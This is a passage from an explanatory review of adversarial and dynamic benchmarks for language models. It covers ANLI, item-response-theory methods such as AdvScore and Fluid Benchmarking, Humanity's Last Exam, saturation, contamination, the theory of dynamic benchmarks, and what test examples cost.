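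Kiela and colleagues accept that the examples can be unnatural. Crowdworkers don't represent the general population, and writing sentences for a researcher isn't ordinary communication. Asking people to fool a model can make their sentences even less natural. Kiela and colleagues therefore recommend combining adversarial examples with other data, preferably text that people produced for their own purposes, so that a test covers both average and worst cases. They also note that ANLI's results did not differ dramatically between models, so the examples' dependence on the target model was not necessarily a big problem yet.

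Combining natural and adversarial examples answers much of Bowman and Dahl's objection about coverage, because the natural examples can test skills the target already has. The adversarial part still has a selection effect, because its examples are the worst cases people found for the target, and another model may fail on quite different ones. A fair comparison of worst cases would need a separate search for each model.

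Kiela and colleagues also compare their changing test sets to the annual competitions in machine translation, where researchers accept that scores from 2014 and 2016 are not comparable. That is a good precedent for changing the test, but all entrants in one year's competition translate the same sentences. By contrast, two models' validated model error rates (vMERs) come from different examples, even if people wrote them in the same month.

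### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Average accuracy on natural inputs estimates how often users will see an error, if their inputs resemble the test inputs. It can't rule out rare failures. A model that makes no errors on 1,000 randomly chosen messages could still have an error rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 errors in a million messages.

The validated model error rate (vMER) depends on the testers as well as the model, so two models' rates are comparable only if similar testers test both under the same conditions. The vMER doesn't estimate how often ordinary users will see an error.

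A single confirmed failure proves that the model can fail in that way. This is enough to refute a claim that a chatbot never reveals customers' addresses, for example, and a developer may need no further evidence before fixing the problem. But it doesn't show how common the failure is. Chatbots can give different answers to the same message, so even the message that caused the failure might cause it on nearly every attempt or on one in a hundred. A single failure also doesn't show whether a competing chatbot is safer, because testers may not have searched that one as thoroughly. Testers who find no failures may still have missed some.

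Selecting examples because they fool a target model largely determines that model's accuracy on them in advance. Any other model's accuracy reflects both its ability and how closely its mistakes resemble the target's. Accuracy on model-fooling examples is therefore none of the three quantities above.

### Estimating the difficulty of each question

Several newer methods try to separate a model's ability from the difficulty of the questions it happened to receive. They use item response theory, which examiners developed for tests taken by people. From a table of who got which questions right, it estimates an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question. In one common version, the probability of a correct answer is:

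P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which is how sharply the probability of a correct answer rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. When ability is one unit higher than difficulty, the probability is 73% if a is 1 and 88% if a is 2. If a is close to zero, strong and weak test-takers do about equally well, which can be a sign that the question is ambiguous or that its recorded answer is wrong.

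### AdvScore: comparing people with models

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, use this theory to check whether a dataset is harder for models than for people. AdvScore, their measure, starts with the probability that a skilled person answers a question correctly and subtracts the probability that a skilled model does, where "skilled" means above the average of the people or models in the study. The score is lower if human experts vary in how well they do on the question, and higher if the question separates stronger from weaker answerers well. A question like "What is a capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state, should therefore score poorly even if models get it wrong.

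| Dataset | Advantage of skilled people over skilled models | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | −0.21 |

TrickMe contains the questions from *Trick Me If You Can*, FM2 contains claims to check against evidence, and Bamboogle contains general-knowledge questions that take two steps to answer. The negative scores mean that skilled models did better than skilled people. A dataset designed to be adversarial may not stay adversarial as models improve.

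Sung and colleagues created AdvQA themselves, with experienced trivia writers and editors, and gave prizes to the writers whose questions had the highest AdvScores. AdvQA's first place is therefore less impressive than it looks. The dataset is also small, with only 182 questions after filtering. The scores depend on which people and models take part. The ten models ranged from a 2020 search-based system to GPT-4 and Llama 3, so "skilled" meant above the average of a group that included some weak models.

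### Fluid Benchmarking: choosing questions for each model

AdvScore evaluates a finished dataset. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, instead choose different questions for each model. They first estimated the difficulty and discrimination of the questions in six existing benchmarks from the results of 102 language models. When a new model takes the test, their method estimates its ability after each answer and picks the next question that should improve the estimate most. That question usually has high discrimination, and the model has about an even chance of getting it right. Questions therefore tend to get harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one.

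The method scores a model by its estimated ability rather than its percentage of correct answers, so a strong model isn't penalised for getting harder questions. Hofmann and colleagues tested it on saved versions of six models from different points in their training. To check validity, they used the score on one benchmark to predict a model's rank on another that tests the same ability. With ten questions per benchmark, the predicted rank was off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 when they used ordinary accuracy on ten random questions. With 500 questions, the errors were 8.3 and 9.1 places. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the method used one-fiftieth as many questions as random selection and still gave more valid and more stable results.

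It also largely avoided the mislabelled examples that adversarial selection tends to include. Its 100-question MMLU tests contained an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.75 for random selection, because mislabelled questions usually have low discrimination.

The method works less well for a model that is better than all 102 models used to estimate the difficulties. Questions that none of the 102 answered correctly all get the same maximum difficulty, so they can't be ranked. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the estimates regularly. A single difficulty for each question also can't show that a question is hard for one model but easy for another, though one model's quirks have little influence on estimates based on 102. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same procedure to safety tests.

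### Dynamic Boundary Evaluation: writing new questions at the right difficulty

Fluid Benchmarking can only choose from existing questions. Kiela and colleagues suggested in 2021 that Dynabench could reward people for finding examples that a model was unsure about, even if it got them right. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, automate a similar idea with software that searches for requests a model handles correctly about half the time. Requests that the model always passes or always fails reveal little about its exact ability.

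The software builds each request from a basic one and up to three additions that make it harder, such as a length limit or a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. The search shifts towards more additions if the model passes too easily and towards fewer if it fails too often. Nine reference models then try each request 40 times, and the software estimates its difficulty from their pass rates. It uses a simpler version of the formula above, in which every request has the same discrimination. The four categories are refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following detailed instructions, and keeping to a correct answer under pressure.

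The search found harder requests for more able models. Across the nine reference models, the correlation between a model's ability and the average difficulty of the requests found for it was between 0.90 and 0.97, depending on the category. A model's own answers would help produce this correlation if they were used to estimate the difficulty of the requests written for it. When the researchers excluded those answers, the correlation was still between 0.82 and 0.97.

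Wang and colleagues also tested five models from other families in all four categories. In seven of the 20 cases, the new model's ability was outside the range of the reference models, so the existing requests could not measure it precisely. The researchers generated about 50 new requests in six of these cases. In five of the six, a quick estimate from a few well-chosen requests then moved closer to the estimate from the full set, though only slightly in one. Some of this improvement was automatic because both estimates now included the same new requests.

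The reference models are fairly small (4 to 72 billion parameters), so many leading models of 2026 would probably fall outside their range too. In three of the four categories, language models also write the final requests and judge the answers, and their mistakes could affect the whole scale. The search is also a poor way to find the worst case, because it aims for requests that a model fails half the time and passes over those it fails every time.

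## How long such tests stay hard and what they cost, compared with fixed test sets

Each new round of examples costs money, so renewing a test makes sense only if it achieves something a fixed test set can't. In 2021, Kiela and colleagues hoped that examples that fool models would justify their higher cost by staying useful for longer. ANLI is now old enough to show whether they do, and Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of questions written by experts, provides a second case.

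### ANLI from 2020 to 2026

In 2020, models that scored above 90% on SNLI and MNLI scored no higher than 50% on ANLI's second and third rounds. GPT-3, given a few examples in its prompt, did barely better than guessing.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report the newest scores in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026). They tested eight large language models on ANLI without training them on it, and reran the RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues had trained on ANLI and other inference data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. RoBERTa's MNLI score is from a smaller version of the model, and Grok answered only 400 items per task.

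| Model | ANLI, average of three rounds | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the task | 56.1 | 87.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2 | 88.9 |
| GPT-4o | 71.4 | 81.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6 | 80.7 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6 | 89.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7 | 74.2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6 | 67.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 51.4 | 88.8 |

Six years after ANLI's release, the best of these models still misclassified more than a fifth of its examples. ANLI also shows differences between models that MNLI no longer shows. The two OLMo models, for example, score half a point apart on MNLI but ten points apart on ANLI.

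The later rounds are still harder, even for models that no writer tried to fool. OLMo 3 32B, after a correction for its bias toward certain answers, scored 74.0 on round 1, 61.1 on round 2 and 56.8 on round 3. RoBERTa scored 73.5, 49.3 and 45.5. Nearly all of OLMo's advantage is in the last two rounds, where the writers were trying to fool RoBERTa, so the selection effect probably accounts for some of it.

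These figures may understate what the strongest models of 2026 can do, so ANLI could be closer to saturation than the table suggests. Only Grok reasoned before answering, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and none of the eight models came from Anthropic. Some models also favour one label whatever the input. Muse Glimmer gave the same label to 56% of the round 1 items, although each label is correct for only a third of them.

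Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also checked whether models were relying on annotation artifacts, by deleting every noun from the inputs. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing was left:

share kept = (score without nouns − guessing) / (normal score − guessing)

With the nouns removed, RoBERTa's score on MNLI fell from 87.8 to 72.8. Guessing scores 33.3, so RoBERTa kept 39.5 of its 54.5 points above chance, or 72%. Every model that answered directly kept between 36% and 72% on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. A good deal of MNLI can therefore be solved from the words that remain, such as negation words. Much less of ANLI can, which suggests that it is hard for roughly the reason its makers intended. Grok was the exception, keeping 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI.

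### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. It has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists, in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. According to Epoch AI, the organisers first tried each question on leading models, then sent only the questions that those models failed to two rounds of expert review.

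*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents its test as a response to models scoring above 90% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and as the last academic test of its kind that anyone would need. In early 2025, a leading model scored 13.4%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from June 2026, reports 53% for Claude Fable 5, although that model refused to answer 9% of the questions. The best score in a table from September 2026 was 61.4%. The comparison is approximate because the 13.4% score excludes questions with images, but that difference is far too small to explain the rise.

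The score on Humanity's Last Exam rose by about 48 points in 20 months, while the best available ANLI average rose by about 22 points in six years. This may be partly because developers have focused much more on Humanity's Last Exam. Its low starting score is also weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the organisers had removed the questions that leading models could answer.

Selecting questions that models get wrong also tends to keep questions whose official answer is wrong. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The organisers partly replicated this finding and started a regularly updated version. In September 2026 they released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. Scores on it now range from 8.8% to 80.2%, so it still separates models well,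 though the leader has limited room to improve. The 80.2% is not comparable with the earlier 61.4% because the questions have changed.

### What happens after publication

ANLI and the original Humanity's Last Exam have been fixed test sets since collection ended, so they are evidence of how long one adversarial set can stay hard, but not of whether a test that organisers keep renewing would stay hard indefinitely.

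Fixed sets in general tend to wear out with age. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and found 29 of them saturated. They compare the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the top five models are practically tied and close to 0 when their scores clearly differ. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of test items instead of the number itself, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate the results.

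The saturation index depends heavily on that choice. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items and the best and fifth-best models score 90% and 88%. With the square root, the standard error is 4.4 points and the index is 0.82, which is high saturation. With all 10,000 items, the standard error is 0.44 points and the index is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues switched from the square root to the full number of items, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18.3% kept their saturation level, out of five possible levels. The finding that saturation increases with age is therefore more reliable than the count of 29.

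They also found that expert-curated benchmarks held up better and that keeping the test items private made no clear difference. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit. Benchmarks constructed in different ways also differed in age, which makes them difficult to compare.

### A theory of dynamic benchmarks

A dynamic benchmark alternates between collecting examples and building models, as ANLI did for three rounds. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked mathematically whether models would keep improving if the rounds continued. Their basic model works like this:

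1. Developers train a classifier on the current mixture of examples. It may get a small share of the mixture wrong, written ε.
2. Writers find all the inputs that this classifier gets wrong. This is far more than real writers could do.
3. The organisers mix the original data with the errors from every round so far, usually in equal parts, and developers train the next classifier.
4. At the end, the classifiers vote on each input, and the majority decides.

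If developers could train a perfect classifier on each mixture, three rounds would be enough. No two classifiers would be wrong about the same input, so a majority vote of the three would always be correct.

Real classifiers make some mistakes even on their training data. Suppose ε is 5% and the original data represent all the inputs that matter. The first classifier gets up to 5% of inputs wrong. Those errors make up half of the second classifier's training mixture, so the second classifier can get up to 10% of them wrong and still meet its 5% limit. Both classifiers are therefore wrong on at most 0.5% of all inputs. By similar reasoning, the first and third are both wrong on at most 0.75%, and the second and third on at most 1.5%. The vote fails only when at least two classifiers are wrong, which happens on at most 2.75% of inputs.

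This bound shrinks with the square of ε, so halving ε cuts it to a quarter. But Shirali and colleagues prove that further rounds can't guarantee that error shrinks faster than this. For any number of rounds and any weighting of the data and votes, there are cases where the final error is at least ε²/8, or about 0.03% when ε is 5%.

This result concerns the worst case, and the possible floor is low. The gap between 2.75% and 0.03% leaves plenty of room for a fourth or tenth round to help in practice. Wallace and colleagues' best model still got 15.6% of its test examples wrong after 20 rounds. Even if ε were that high, the floor would be only 0.3%, so the theorem is consistent with the benefit they found from many rounds.

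Shirali and colleagues simulated the process with SNLI and with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, to see whether progress stalls outside specially constructed cases. They first removed every example that a base classifier got wrong, so a perfect score was possible. In each round they trained a new classifier and gave more weight to the examples it missed. They repeated the simulation 100 times for the photographs and 50 times for SNLI. The average error never reached zero, and on the photographs, runs that started badly tended to stay bad.

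The simulations used small models and no human writers. They gave more weight to old examples, whereas people can write new ones that add something the dataset lacked. The simulations are evidence that progress can stall under ordinary conditions, but not that a project like Dynabench would stall after three rounds.

Wrong labels make matters worse. In a task with two labels, suppose 5% of inputs have random labels and a classifier gets 1% of the others wrong. It will disagree with about half of the random labels, or 2.5% of all inputs, but make real mistakes on only 0.95%. Nearly three-quarters of the apparent errors will then be bad labels, and the next classifier will train on them. Shirali and colleagues prove that bad labels can come to make up a substantial share of the training mixture in this way. Their model has no validators to catch bad labels, so the result is a strong argument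 for paying for validation.

### The hierarchical alternative

Shirali and colleagues also describe a design that can do better. The organisers run the three-round process once and treat the resulting vote as a single model. Writers look for that model's errors, which are added to the starting data for a second three-round process. The errors of the second combined model go into a third process in the same way. The three combined models then vote. The guaranteed upper limit on error shrinks with the cube of ε, so halving ε cuts the limit to an eighth.

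This design takes nine rounds of writing instead of three, and another level would take 27. The longest experiment that Shirali and colleagues knew of had 20 rounds. Organisers can't save time by running the processes side by side, because separate groups of writers might find the same weaknesses. The finished system must also run nine classifiers for every input. Shirali and colleagues therefore offer the design mainly as proof that better arrangements exist.

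### Forgetting earlier rounds

The stall results from a kind of forgetting, in which a new model fails on inputs that earlier models handled. Kiela and colleagues had foreseen that this could make progress cyclical, but they expected writers to correct any lasting weakness eventually, as long as earlier rounds still counted.

Shirali and colleagues' proof shows that keeping old examples in the training data does not guarantee that a model will still classify them correctly. Their mixture includes the errors from every round, but each round's share shrinks as new ones are added. Once there are 20 equal parts, each is 5% of the data, so a classifier with a 5% error limit could misclassify every example in one part and still meet its target.

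Kiela and colleagues recommend scoring each model on all rounds. This can reveal forgetting, as long as the organisers publish a separate score for each round. Suppose a model loses 20 points on round 1 and gains 5 on each of four later rounds of the same size. Its average stays the same, so the average alone would hide the loss. The older rounds have also been public for longer, so later models are more likely to have trained on them.

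### Contamination and fresh items

Contamination occurs when test items get into a model's training data, so the model can reproduce an answer from that data instead of working it out. Any published test set is at risk because developers train language models on huge amounts of web text.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could check this directly for OLMo, because its makers publish its training data. They searched an earlier version of that data for 13-word sequences from the test items. They found matches for 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round and 71% in its second, compared with 21% for MNLI. This is unsurprising, because ANLI's early passages come from Wikipedia. In both datasets, only 1% to 4% of the hypotheses long enough to check had matches. OLMo was probably trained on many of ANLI's passages but few of the sentences that crowdworkers wrote about them.

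When a model's training data is secret, researchers have to rely on indirect signs of memorisation, which can mislead. In one common test, the model guesses a missing word from a test item, and a high success rate suggests memorisation. Qwen3.8-27B guessed 43% to 70% of the words in two-sentence tasks, but many of the missing words also appeared in the other sentence, where the model could copy them. With those words excluded, the rate was 23% to 35%, and no benchmark stood out.

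Items whose premises were in OLMo's data were also no more likely than other items to still be answered correctly after words were deleted or reordered. This suggests that models don't rely on memory to answer altered inputs, but it doesn't show whether contamination raises scores on unaltered inputs. The search would also have missed reworded copies.

New items are a more reliable safeguard. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 items from Wikipedia text added after 1 September 2026. People wrote the source sentences, language models wrote most of the hypotheses, and 14 volunteers checked the labels. The hypotheses in 168 items imitated MNLI's style, those in another 148 avoided its best-known artifacts, and the remaining 52 items paired old and new versions of Wikipedia sentences.

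No model could have seen these items, yet all eight scored between 93% and 100% on the first two groups. Fresh items can be much easier than old adversarial ones, and they can have the same artifacts as older items. A classifier given only the hypothesis was right on 65.5% of the new items in MNLI's style, compared with 41.9% of those written to avoid artifacts. Writing new items removes the risk of memorised answers, but it takes separate work to make them hard and free of shortcuts.

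It is also difficult to keep test items fresh. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept their items private until publication, but to test commercial models they had to send the items to the companies' servers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of reasoning tests, refused to send its private questions to Claude Fable 5 because of Anthropic's data retention requirement, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Testers who write inputs against a live commercial model face the same problem, because the provider receives each input as soon as they submit it.

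### What the examples cost

Kiela and colleagues obtained approximate costs from the makers of three inference datasets. A validated example cost about $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI, while writing and checking an ANLI example cost about $1.00.

ANLI's figure of one dollar per example may understate the price of a usable test item. If it is an average over all examples, including those the model got right, each confirmed error cost about $10.50, because only 9.52% of examples were confirmed errors. The other examples were still useful for training. The price also rises as models improve. Writers produced about five and a half examples per confirmed error in round 1 and nearly twelve in round 3.

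ANLI looks like good value compared with MNLI if the $1.00 price is right, but not yet if the $10.50 price is. To give the same value as MNLI, it has to stay useful about 1.6 times as long at the lower price and about 16 times as long at the higher one. GLUE, which includes MNLI, saturated in about a year, while ANLI was still separating some models after six years.

Expert questions cost far more. Scale AI describes a prize fund of $500,000 for Humanity's Last Exam, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That averages $200 for each of the 2,500 questions, before any payment to reviewers or staff. Most questions won no money, though contributors could also become co-authors of the paper. Kiela and colleagues similarly hoped that a place on Dynabench's leaderboard would attract people who enjoy breaking models.

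Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's study was at the cheap end. They spent $126 in total on commercial models, including those used to write the new hypotheses. Unpaid volunteers checked the items, taking a median of 21 seconds on each, which would cost about nine cents at $15 an hour. Most items had only one checker, and no checker was a native English speaker, so a more careful version would cost several times as much.

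AdaTest's cost is mostly the tester's time. At the 0.6 to 2 failures per minute found in short sessions, an engineer earning $60 an hour would find failures for roughly $0.50 to $1.70 each. That excludes the cost of any independent check of the failures, and the rate would probably fall as a topic ran out of new ones.

### The three approaches compared

| | Fixed test set | Crowd rounds | AdaTest-style testing |
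|---|---|---|---|
| Freshness | Declines after publication, as items can enter training data | New in each round, but a finished round is a fixed set | New in each session, but saved tests age too |
| Comparability | High, because all models get the same inputs | Low between rounds; on a finished round, the target model is at a disadvantage | Low, because the search follows one model's failures |
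| Coverage | Common cases in the source text; few rare ones | Weaknesses the writers find; may omit skills the target already has | Detailed within a topic; misses what neither the tester nor the proposing model thinks of |
| Cost | $0.50 to $0.64 per crowdsourced inference example; about $200 in prizes per expert question | About $1.00 per ANLI example, possibly $10.50 per confirmed error, and more in later rounds | Mainly the tester's time, perhaps $0.50 to $1.70 per failure |
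| Speed | Slow to build, quick to reuse | About a day to several months per round | First failures within minutes |
| Use for repair | Limited, because training on the items spoils the test | Large training sets, which work best with ordinary examples mixed in | Dozens of tests per topic, with a new search after each repair |
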